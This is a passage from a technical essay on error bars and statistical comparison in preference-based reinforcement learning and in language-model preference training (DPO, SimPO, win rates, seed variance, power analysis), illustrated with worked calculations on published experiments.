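The variance across subsamples is 50% of the variance across fresh samples for a pool of 200, and 42% for a pool of 173. The subsamples are too similar because any two share many pairs, about 50 on average for the larger pool.

The error is worse for the mean over ten subsamples. With a pool of 200 pairs, estimating this mean's variance from the spread between subsamples gives $S^2/2000$. But all ten subsamples come from the same pool, whose own sampling error adds $S^2/200$. The true variance is therefore 11 times the estimate, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the estimate. The standard deviation between subsamples happens to equal the standard error of the pool's average here, so the mistake is dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$. With a pool of 173 pairs, the true standard error is 3.8 times the estimate.

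These figures are only a guide, because a trained agent's return is not a simple average over pairs. The ten runs do capture variation from initial weights and exploration, assuming those differed between seeds. If most of the variation came from these two sources, the published standard errors could be nearly right.

The subsamples also leave the crowd's answers fixed. Individual quirks probably matter little, because there were so many participants and even the busiest gave only 1,897 answers. It could matter more that they all used one company's internal labelling platform and read the same instructions for each task. The experiment can't show how other instructions would have changed the results.

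### Labellers as a source of variance

The fewer labellers an experiment has, the more its results depend on who they are. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate segments one at a time, using as many grades as they liked. Some used four and others up to 12. In *CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose informative queries, each participant answered six queries per task. A few of the learned rewards were outliers, possibly because some participants hadn't followed the instructions.

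Labellers also work at different speeds. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts each spent 21 minutes with each of two labelling tools, and the number of labels was one of the results. Fixing the time makes sense for testing a tool, but it gives runs with faster labellers more data. Fixing the number of labels removes that source of variance.

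A statistical model can treat the labeller as a random effect, which assumes that the people in the experiment are a random sample from a larger population. Each labeller shifts the scores of their runs by some amount, and the variance of these shifts is added to the earlier formula as another component. This suits claims about how well a method works with people in general. If a robot only has to please its owner, the owner is the whole population, so the labeller should be a fixed effect.

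Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, in addition to the earlier invented values of 8 for label sets, 12 for seeds and 20 for episodes. The experiment has ten runs, each with fresh labels and ten evaluation episodes.

| Who labels | Actual standard error | Treating the ten runs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| One person labels every run | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Five people label two runs each | 6.7 | 5.8 |
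| Ten people label one run each | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The same ten people share the queries in every run | 5.9 | 5.0 |

All four designs need the same number of answers. Using a new labeller for each run gives the most precise mean and, as with fresh label sets, the ordinary standard error is correct. Sharing each run's queries among the same labellers is just as precise if a run responds to the average of its labellers. But all the runs then have the same average, so the spread between them doesn't measure how much the results depend on who the labellers are. The 2017 Atari runs, which contractors labelled together, had a similar design.

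### Recent studies with several human runs

Muslimani and Taylor used a different labeller for each run of a method. They compared PEBBLE with a version that first trains its reward model on poor behaviour labelled with the lowest possible reward. Seven people labelled runs of a task in which the agent swings up a pendulum, and 12 labelled runs of a similar task with a pole on a cart. Muslimani and Taylor call this a between-subjects design, but the runs come in pairs because each person labelled one run with each method. On each task, the new version was significantly better in final performance or in average performance during training. Although the tasks were easy enough to need only 40 or 48 labels per run, a session took 1 to 1.5 hours.

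*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also had each participant train one agent with ratings and one with preferences. However, one of its figures shows only the three most successful non-experts, with standard errors over their three runs. Those error bars don't measure uncertainty about people in general. For example, the best three of ten normally distributed results average about 1.1 standard deviations above the true mean and tend to lie close together. The appendix includes the results for every participant, which are much more useful.

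In the experiments in *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers labelled 400 queries per run on a task in which a robot arm opens a window. The results are averages over five seeds, and no volunteer labelled the same run twice. Each clip appeared with its total reward, as a hint for close pairs. In some comparisons most people still preferred the clip with the lower total. Even so, the hint probably made their labels agree more with the benchmark's reward and with each other, so runs with unaided labellers might vary more.

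*CLARIFY* (2025), which tests a way of avoiding ambiguous queries, used three seeds per method and new labels for each run. Its authors did the labelling, so the spread across runs includes their mistakes and inconsistencies but gives little indication of how results would differ with people who had never seen the tasks.

Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on each person's 100 ratings and one agent on each reward model. Seven people took part in the Reacher task, giving 35 agents per method. The plots show one average curve per person, and the person is the right unit for a claim about people. This design separates variation between seeds from variation between people's ratings. But each person rated the segments only once, so it can't distinguish lasting differences in taste from mistakes made that day.

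| Experiment | Labellers | Runs per method on each task | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors and authors | 1 | New for each run |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Contractors | 1 with the full number of labels | New for each run |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 2,033 people | 10 | Overlapping subsamples |
| Muslimani and Taylor | 16 people | 7 or 12 | New person for each run |
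| *Residual Reward Models* | 5 volunteers | 5 | New for each run |
| *CLARIFY* | The authors | 3 | New for each run |
| Kharyal and colleagues | 8 people | 30 or 35 | Five runs per person's ratings |

Seven people are enough to estimate the mean roughly, but not to estimate how much people differ. If each person's average is drawn from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between people runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate.

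### Resampling people and counting votes

When some people labelled more runs than others, or the scores are skewed, a clustered bootstrap that resamples labellers instead of label sets can replace the formula. With seven labellers, the correction factor given earlier is $\sqrt{7/6}$, or about 1.08.

Labels from a crowd need a different procedure because each one combines many people's votes. The program draws participants with replacement, counts the votes again, and trains new agents on the new majority labels. This takes computing time but no further labelling. It works for a fixed collection of pairs, such as the first round in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't work for later rounds, because a changed label would have led to different behaviour and therefore to different queries, on which nobody voted.

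Few labels would change on pairs with a clear majority. Suppose that 60% of the population prefers one segment and everyone picks a side. A majority of 50 voters would choose that segment about 90% of the time, tie 4% of the time and choose the other 6% of the time. A single person would choose the other segment 40% of the time, so a majority label varies much less than one person's answer.

A majority vote also discards information, because a 30–20 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Metcalf and colleagues tried to use this information by training on the 100 pairs that labellers agreed on most in the first round. Compared with training on random pairs, the normalised return fell from 0.87 to 0.56 on Walk and from 0.66 to 0.55 on Stand, but rose from 1.01 to 1.08 on Run. Easy pairs alone apparently don't make a good training set, although the paper gives no spread for these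 figures either.

Repeated votes are also an inefficient way to train an agent, though they are useful for measuring agreement, which was one of Metcalf and colleagues' aims. If each answer on a clear-cut pair has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time and provides about 0.82 bits of information. Three answers on three different pairs would provide up to 1.6 bits. Metcalf and colleagues' design required 100,000 answers per task, which would have been enough for 100 complete runs, each with its own 1,000 queries and one answer per query.

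## Preference training of language models

When the agent is a language model, the prompt is the starting state and one written response is a whole episode. A query is a pair of responses to the same prompt. Most of these tasks have no known reward, so researchers usually report a win rate instead of the true return. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers the trained model's response to a reference model's.

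### Training with and without a reward model

The older approach resembles the control experiments. Researchers fit a reward model to the label set with the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning. To limit exploitation of flaws in the reward model, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, training maximises

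$$E[\hat r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Solving for the reward gives

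$$\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a query answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}.$$

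Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with no reinforcement learning step. Kaufmann and colleagues note that for a long time hardly anyone trained policies directly on preferences, until language models revived interest.

DPO removes the variation due to the reward model's seed and to the responses sampled during reinforcement learning. The label set still matters, and so do several other things that a repetition of the experiment could draw again:

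| Source | What could change |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Training prompts, the responses in each pair, the labels |
| Pretraining seed | The weights that all later training starts from |
| Reward-model seed | Initial weights of the reward output, order of the labels |
| Policy-training seed | Order of the data, responses sampled during training |
| Sampled answers | The responses that the finished model gives in the test |
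| Test prompts | Which prompts the benchmark contains |
| Judge | The judging model, its instructions, the order of the two answers |

### The standard error of a win rate

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the test prompts are an independent sample and the model wins with probability $p$, each score has variance $p(1-p)$. The standard error of the win rate over $n$ prompts is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

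AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, has 805 prompts. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.0176,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. The multiplier of 1.96 is fine here because there are hundreds of scores. Halving the standard error would take 3,220 prompts.

If a tie counts as half a win, the formula gives a standard error that is slightly too large. For example, if a fifth of the comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the variance is 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the standard error is 1.6 points. The simplest method is to divide the standard deviation of the 805 scores by $\sqrt{805}$, which works with or without ties.

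All 805 responses come from one trained model, so this interval leaves out the variation that retraining would produce. It is appropriate for deciding whether to use that model, but treating it as evidence about the training method would be pseudo-replication.

Error bars over seeds do not include the variation that comes from the choice of test questions. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), results on reasoning tasks have standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. The untrained baseline has a standard deviation of zero because it always gives the same answers to the same questions. Its accuracy would almost certainly be different on a new set of questions, and so would the accuracy of the trained models.

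### Several answers to the same prompt

Researchers sometimes sample several answers to each prompt. These answers aren't independent, because some prompts are easier for the model than others.

Suppose the model wins 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. Its overall win rate is 50%, and the variance of a single score is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from differences between prompts ($V_P$) and 0.16 from differences between answers to the same prompt ($V_A$). With $m$ answers to each of $n$ prompts,

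$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_P + V_A/m}{n}}.$$

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Correct standard error | Treating all answers as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 3,220 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 16 | 12,880 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |

However many answers the researcher samples, the standard error can't fall below about 1.1 points without more prompts. As with label sets, the simplest correct method is to use the spread between the 805 prompt averages. If some prompts have more answers than others, a clustered standard error does the same job. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$ with score $y_{ij}$, and $N$ answers in total, it is

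$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\sum_j (y_{ij}-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

Test questions can also form clusters. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out what someone did to a physical apparatus from pictures of its interior. Its 1,180 questions come from 200 simulated episodes. Most episodes supply six questions, covering the first event, the first two events, and so on. For a model that answers 57.2% correctly, treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If all the answers within an episode were right or wrong together, the standard error would be 3.5 points. The correct figure probably lies between these.

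Testing several trained models on the same prompts has the same effect as the shared starting positions described earlier. For the invented win rates above, with one answer per prompt, suppose that retraining shifts the model's chance of winning on every prompt by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The spread between five runs would typically give a standard error of 1.1 points, but the actual standard error for new runs and new prompts would be 1.5 points.

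### What the judge adds

A judge that makes random errors pulls the measured win rate towards 50%, much as random flips affect preference labels. If the judge is wrong on 10% of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 58% on average. Using more prompts would narrow the confidence interval, but it would still centre on about 58%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reduced this problem by asking the judge, Google's PaLM 2, to compare the two responses to each prompt 16 times, eight in each order, and using the majority verdict. Using both orders also counteracts any tendency to favour a response because of its position. Repetition can't remove a consistent preference for, say, longer answers, so *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports length-controlled win rates, which adjust for answer length, alongside the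 ordinary ones.

The treatment of ties can make a larger difference than the choice of prompts. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a language model score both responses from 1 to 5 in 60,829 pairs from an existing dataset, and tried several ways of obtaining the scores. When they averaged over the model's probabilities for the five possible scores, the dataset's preferred response scored higher in 76.7% of pairs, and there were no ties. When they used the score the model wrote, the figure was 75.4%, with 14.7% ties.

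Melikidze and colleagues counted this difference in favour of the probabilities. The standard error of each percentage is about 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. However, the comparison counts every tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, the written scores would reach 82.7% and come out ahead. These percentages alone therefore don't establish which method is better, though the team had other evidence for their choice, including better results on a separate benchmark.

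### Reward models that agree until training begins

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran an early, unusually thorough study of reward-model seeds. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed between copies of the same size. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

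The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples similar to the training data. The largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or model size.

The reward models disagreed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select responses. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest predicted reward. With $n = 16$, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed far more than chance. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, particularly when the penalty for diverging from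 the starting model was small.

As in the corridor example, the reward depends more on the seed in regions without labels, and training moves the language model towards responses unlike the labelled ones. A small standard deviation in held-out accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the policies will be similar.

Reward models with the same pretraining seed shared more errors than those with different pretraining seeds. They scored each other's top-scoring responses too high, while reward models with other pretraining seeds scored those responses much lower. So combining five reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than combining five with the same one, but neither method removed the errors that all the models made.

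Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model five times, so most later studies start every run from the same public weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *CaveBench* both do this, so their standard deviations don't include variation from the pretraining seed.

### Changing the seed and repeating it

ActiveUltraFeedback is a system for choosing which responses to compare. Thirty language models answer each prompt, a selection rule picks two of the answers, and a judge model labels the pair. To measure how stable their tests were, Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model five times with different seeds and five times with the seed fixed at 42. They did the same for a reward model. The runs with seed 42 vary only because of hardware and software noise.

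The table shows standard deviations in percentage points. The reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six categories. Its Ties category tests how well a reward model handles similar answers.

| Training | Score | Five seeds | Seed 42 five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Instruction following | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DPO | Mean of four benchmarks | 0.3 | 0.4 |
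| Reward model | Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward model | Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward model | Mean of six categories | 1.1 | 0.4 |

For DPO, changing the seed added no detectable variation beyond the noise present with a fixed seed. But the reward model's Ties score varied nine times as much across seeds as across repetitions of one seed. With five runs in each group, a ratio that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. Melikidze and colleagues reasonably conclude that the instability comes from initial weights and data order, not from the hardware.

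Averaging over categories hides most of the variation in the Ties score, which has a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Ties counts for only a sixth of the mean, which has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The Ties score is therefore more useful than the mean to someone who needs a reward model that can separate similar answers.

The Safety scores show why repeating one seed is no substitute for trying several. In five runs with seed 42, the reward model gained an average of 54.6 points over the base model, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. Across five seeds, the average gain was 45.3 points. The seed 42 runs gave consistent results, but their average was about nine points above the five-seed average.

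The size of the seed effect also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the five-seed test with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The next table compares the spread between seeds on AlpacaEval 2 with the standard error due to prompts. The standard errors are approximate because they are calculated as if every comparison were a win or a loss.

| Algorithm | Win rate | Standard error from 805 prompts | Standard deviation between seeds |
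|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.1% | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| SimPO | 35.6% | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IPO | 38.7% | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |

The usual interval over prompts includes most of the uncertainty for DPO but misses most of it for SimPO and IPO. DPO models trained on pairs from one of the new selection rules reached win rates of about 33% with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so higher win rates don't seem to explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues describe all their setups as highly stable, which is fair for the average over benchmarks but not for the SimPO and IPO win rates.

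They also repeated the pair selection with five seeds for each of two selection rules. For both rules, the mean score over four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. To save computing time, they kept the candidate responses and the judge's scores fixed, so the standard deviation doesn't include the variation that new responses or judgements would add.

These repeated runs also cast some doubt on the paper's main results. The DeltaUCB rule gained 33.9 points on RewardBench 2 in the main results, but an average of 28.2 in the five repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The repeated runs may have used different settings, or the main results may have benefited from tuning.

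### Two seeds in CaveBench

Lin and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on examples from CaveBench, then trained it further with several preference methods. They ran SimPO and KTO with two seeds each. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The two runs of each method used the same starting model, preference data and test questions.

| Method and seed | Four events | Five events | Six events | All questions |
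|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, first seed | 35.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% | 47.8% |
| KTO, second seed | 41.5% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 50.3% |
| SimPO, first seed | 57.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 57.2% |
| SimPO, second seed | 55.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 57.2% |

The two KTO runs differ by 6.5 points on questions with four events but by only 2.5 points overall. The second run answered 30 more questions correctly, 26 of them with four or five events. The overall difference is smaller because it includes hundreds of questions on which the runs did about equally well.

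The gap at five events only weakly confirms the gap at four, because both sets of questions come from the same 200 episodes. A reader who picks out the largest of several gaps will also tend to overestimate it. A difference of 13 answers in 200 doesn't necessarily mean one model is better at four-event questions in general. If the two models disagreed on more than 44 of the 200 questions, a difference of 13 would be within the range expected by chance.

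The two SimPO runs both answered 675 of the 1,180 questions correctly, so their overall scores have a standard deviation of zero, but a third run might not score 675. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, if the scores are normally distributed. Two seeds therefore can't rule out a large instability, although they did reveal one for KTO.

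### Whether one run is enough

The main argument for single runs is that repeating them takes too much compute. Melikidze and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours, including failed experiments, so running everything five times would have taken a million. For the largest models, even a second run may be infeasible. A single run is also enough if the claim concerns one finished model.

Researchers can measure some of the variance between runs without repeating the whole pipeline. In ActiveUltraFeedback, generating and scoring the responses took most of the computing time, so retraining only the final model on the existing data takes comparatively little. Retraining alone leaves out variation from the preference data, but it would have been enough to reveal the spread in the SimPO and IPO win rates.

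Small models take less compute to train, which makes it easier to repeat runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to describe a language model's internal activity in words. Over five seeds, DPO raised its main score by an average of 0.089 (standard deviation 0.010, 95% interval 0.077 to 0.101), so the improvement on this test set doesn't depend on one lucky run. With three seeds, *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which applies DPO to selected layers of a model, found clear differences in loss between some of its variants, but the intervals for other differences included zero.

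A few seeds per setting can also add up to a good estimate of the spread. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on 11 mixtures of data with three seeds for each mixture, then combined the 11 standard deviations $s_i$ into

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} s_i^2}.$$

With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be up to six times the estimate. If the true standard deviation is the same for every mixture and the runs are independent, it could be only about 40% above the estimate combined across mixtures. The results ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 depending on the model and the sequence of training stages, and DPO generally reduced the spread.

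It's less clear whether spreads measured on small models apply to large ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models disagreed at every size up to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently more stable. A small model is therefore useful for detecting instability, but its standard deviation isn't a reliable error bar for a model a hundred times larger.

Some reporting practices take almost no effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives the mean, the variance and the seeds used, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports its development seed separately from the three seeds in its comparison with SimPO.

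A rough estimate of the seed effect also helps in deciding how to spend a budget. With the AlpacaEval figures from ActiveUltraFeedback, the approximate standard errors for new runs and new prompts would be:

| Design | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 805 prompts | 1.3 points | 4.0 points |
| One run, 8,050 prompts | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Three runs, 805 prompts | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |

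Ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error for DPO much more than two extra runs would. For SimPO, the extra prompts would barely reduce it, while the extra runs would cut it by a third. The estimated spread of 3.6 points between runs comes from only five seeds, so the true spread could be from about 2 to 10 points, but even 2 points would be larger than the error from the prompts.

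## Comparing two methods

To compare two methods, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between their means. The Walker results in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* give an example. With 10% of labels flipped, five runs of PEBBLE had a mean return of 864 and a standard deviation of 87, and five runs of SURF had a mean of 716 and a standard deviation of 64. If all the runs are independent, the variances of the two means add, so the standard error of the difference is

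$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{87^2}{5}+\frac{64^2}{5}} \approx 48.$$

The difference itself is 148 points. Welch's method turns it into an interval without assuming that the two methods vary equally. It uses a $t$ multiplier, as for a single mean, but the multiplier depends on both samples through a quantity called the degrees of freedom. A single sample of $n$ runs has $n-1$ of them. For two samples, with $a$ and $b$ for the two terms under the square root,

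$$\nu = \frac{(a+b)^2}{\dfrac{a^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{b^2}{n_B-1}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is about 7.3 and the multiplier is 2.34, so the 95% interval is 148 ± 113, or 35 to 261. PEBBLE probably has the higher mean under these conditions, but its lead could be small or very large.

RUNE had a mean of 869, five points above PEBBLE's. The interval for that difference is −124 to 134. With only five runs of each method, we can't determine which is better, or even conclude that they are about equally good.

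### Overlapping error bars

Readers often compare methods by checking whether their error bars overlap, which can miss a real difference. On Walker, the separate 95% t-intervals are 756 to 972 for PEBBLE and 637 to 795 for SURF. They overlap by about 40 points, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Independent errors partly cancel, so if two means have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is only 1.41 times as large. When bars of one standard error just touch, the means are 2 standard errors apart, or 1.41 standard errors of the difference. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between two equally good methods, is then about 0.16. When 95% intervals just touch, the means are 3.92 standard errors apart, or 2.77 standard errors of the difference, and the p-value is about 0.006.

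With few runs, the exact values change a little. The table assumes normally distributed scores and equal sample standard deviations.

| Runs per method | ±1 standard error | ±1 standard deviation | 95% t-intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p = 0.23 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.004 |
| 5 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.013 | p = 0.004 |
| 10 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.0003 | p = 0.005 |
| Very many | p = 0.16 | p ≈ 0 | p = 0.006 |

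A small gap between two methods' standard-error bars is weak evidence that the methods differ, while their 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. Touching standard-deviation bars don't correspond to any fixed strength of evidence, because their length doesn't depend on the number of runs.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that when the intervals for two methods overlap, researchers should compute an interval for the difference. They don't always do so themselves. For example, they question a published claim that one Atari algorithm, M-IQN, beats another, Rainbow, because the two intervals "strikingly overlap". Heavy overlap is a good reason for doubt, but the interval for the difference is still needed.

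### GAPO and SimPO

*Learning Where It Matters* introduces GAPO, a preference-training method for language models. GAPO briefly shifts the model's parameters in a direction that weakens its preferences, and gives less weight to the pairs of responses whose predicted preference weakens most. The main comparison on new seeds is with SimPO. Three runs of each method, all starting from the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, had these win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

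- GAPO: mean 38.19%, standard deviation 0.48 points
- SimPO: mean 33.83%, standard deviation 1.40 points

The difference is 4.36 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48^2}{3}+\frac{1.40^2}{3}} = \sqrt{0.077+0.653} \approx 0.85.$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from SimPO, whose standard deviation is estimated from only three runs. Welch's formula therefore gives about 2.5 degrees of freedom, slightly more than the two from SimPO's runs alone. With so few degrees of freedom, the standard error is multiplied by 3.6 to get the 95% interval, which is 4.36 ± 3.09, or about 1.3 to 7.4 points.

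The interval lies above zero, so if the scores are roughly normal, the advantage is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. Three scores per method are too few to check whether the scores are roughly normal.

This calculation holds fixed the starting model, the preference dataset, each method's settings, the judge and the 805 test prompts, which all six runs share. The choice of prompts alone could affect the difference more than the seeds do. With one model from each method, it would give the difference a standard error of about 1.7 points if the two models' scores on a prompt had a correlation of 0.5. Averaging three models per method would reduce this somewhat, but an interval that allowed for new prompts would still be considerably wider than the one calculated here, and allowing for new preference data could widen it further.

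### Pairing

If a run of one method shares something with a run of the other that raises or lowers both scores, the shared effect drops out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores in each pair, the standard error of the mean difference over $n$ pairs is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

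The GAPO experiment used the same three seeds for both methods. Individual scores are available for the length-controlled win rate:

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | 33.89% | 34.34% | 35.30% | 34.51% |
| SimPO | 30.44% | 30.88% | 33.01% | 31.44% |
| Difference | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.29 | 3.07 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods is 0.2 to 5.9 points if the runs are treated as independent. Pairing the runs by seed narrows it to 1.4 to 4.7 points, because the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.99 across seeds.

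Pairing has some justification, since runs with the same seed may process the training data in the same order. However, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, appears by chance in one of ten sets of three unrelated pairs. A researcher should decide whether to pair before seeing the scores, because choosing the shorter interval afterwards makes that interval less reliable.

The paper also emphasises that the worst GAPO run beat the best SimPO run. With three runs of each method, complete separation in one direction or the other would occur one time in ten even if the methods were equally good. The t-intervals provide stronger evidence, but only because they assume a normal distribution.

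### Sharing labels between methods

In preference-based experiments, researchers can train both methods on the same label sets. This removes the shared part of the label effect from the difference between their scores. For example, if a label set contains few clips of the robot walking, PEBBLE and RIME may both do badly. But label errors will hurt PEBBLE more than RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, so part of the label effect remains in the difference.

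In the earlier invented example, the variance was 64 for label sets, 144 for seeds and 400 for episodes. Suppose 48 of the 64 is common to both methods and the other 16 is specific to each method. Each method gets ten runs with ten evaluation episodes per run.

| Label sets | Actual standard error of the difference | Treating all runs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| One for each method | 12.8 | 6.1 |
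| One, shared by both methods | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Ten for each method | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Ten, shared by both methods | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Using the same label set for both methods makes the comparison much more precise, but the usual calculation still understates the error for a claim about new labels. It omits how the label set affects each method differently, and running more seeds would not reduce that effect. If each method is run once on each of ten shared label sets, the ten paired differences give the correct standard error of 6.3.

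In online training, using the same seeds for two methods does little to pair their runs, because the methods soon behave differently and so produce different queries. The correlation between their final scores is then probably close to zero.

Pairing unrelated runs is valid but loses information. Five pairs have four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for two independent groups of five, so the confidence interval is about 20% wider on average. The correlation between paired runs has to exceed about 0.3 with five runs per method, or about 0.6 with three, before pairing narrows the interval on average. In online experiments, using the same starting positions for both methods in the final evaluation can still provide some pairing.

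### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their true means differ by $d$ standard deviations. With $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The observed difference has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving $d\sigma = 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ gives

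$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to a measured standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

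The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples because it treats the standard deviation as known. The next table corrects for this, and its last column applies the results to the invented method with a standard deviation of 90.

| Runs per method | Difference detected 80% of the time | In points of return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 280 |
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations | 180 |
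| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 120 |
| 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 80 |
| 100 | 0.4 standard deviations | 36 |

Most of the simulated-teacher experiments described earlier used between three and ten runs. They can detect large improvements but will usually miss an improvement of half a standard deviation. If RUNE's true lead over PEBBLE on Walker were five points, confirming it would take about 5,000 runs of each method.

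Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per method and a true difference of one standard deviation, only about 29% of experiments give a significant result. The observed difference must be at least 1.46 sample standard deviations to be significant. If researchers published only significant results, the literature would therefore overstate the improvement considerably.

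Colas and colleagues explain how the number of seeds affects the rates of false alarms and missed differences for the t-test and a bootstrap test. They warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong when the scores don't satisfy a test's assumptions. Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small samples, which makes false alarms more common. With five normally distributed scores per method, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the difference would exclude zero roughly 12% of the time even if the methods were equal.

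False positives can look convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues, gives an example much like the one from Colas and colleagues, in which ten identically configured runs split into two very different groups of five. The 2017 runs used the algorithm TRPO on a simulated running robot, and a t-test averaged over the course of training gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

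If the groups were formed at random, a valid test of one score per run would give a p-value that small only about once in 600 attempts. But there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other typically gives a p-value of about 0.003 when the scores are normally distributed. The experiment therefore shows how different two sets of five runs can look, but not how often this happens by chance.

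### The cost of finding the best method

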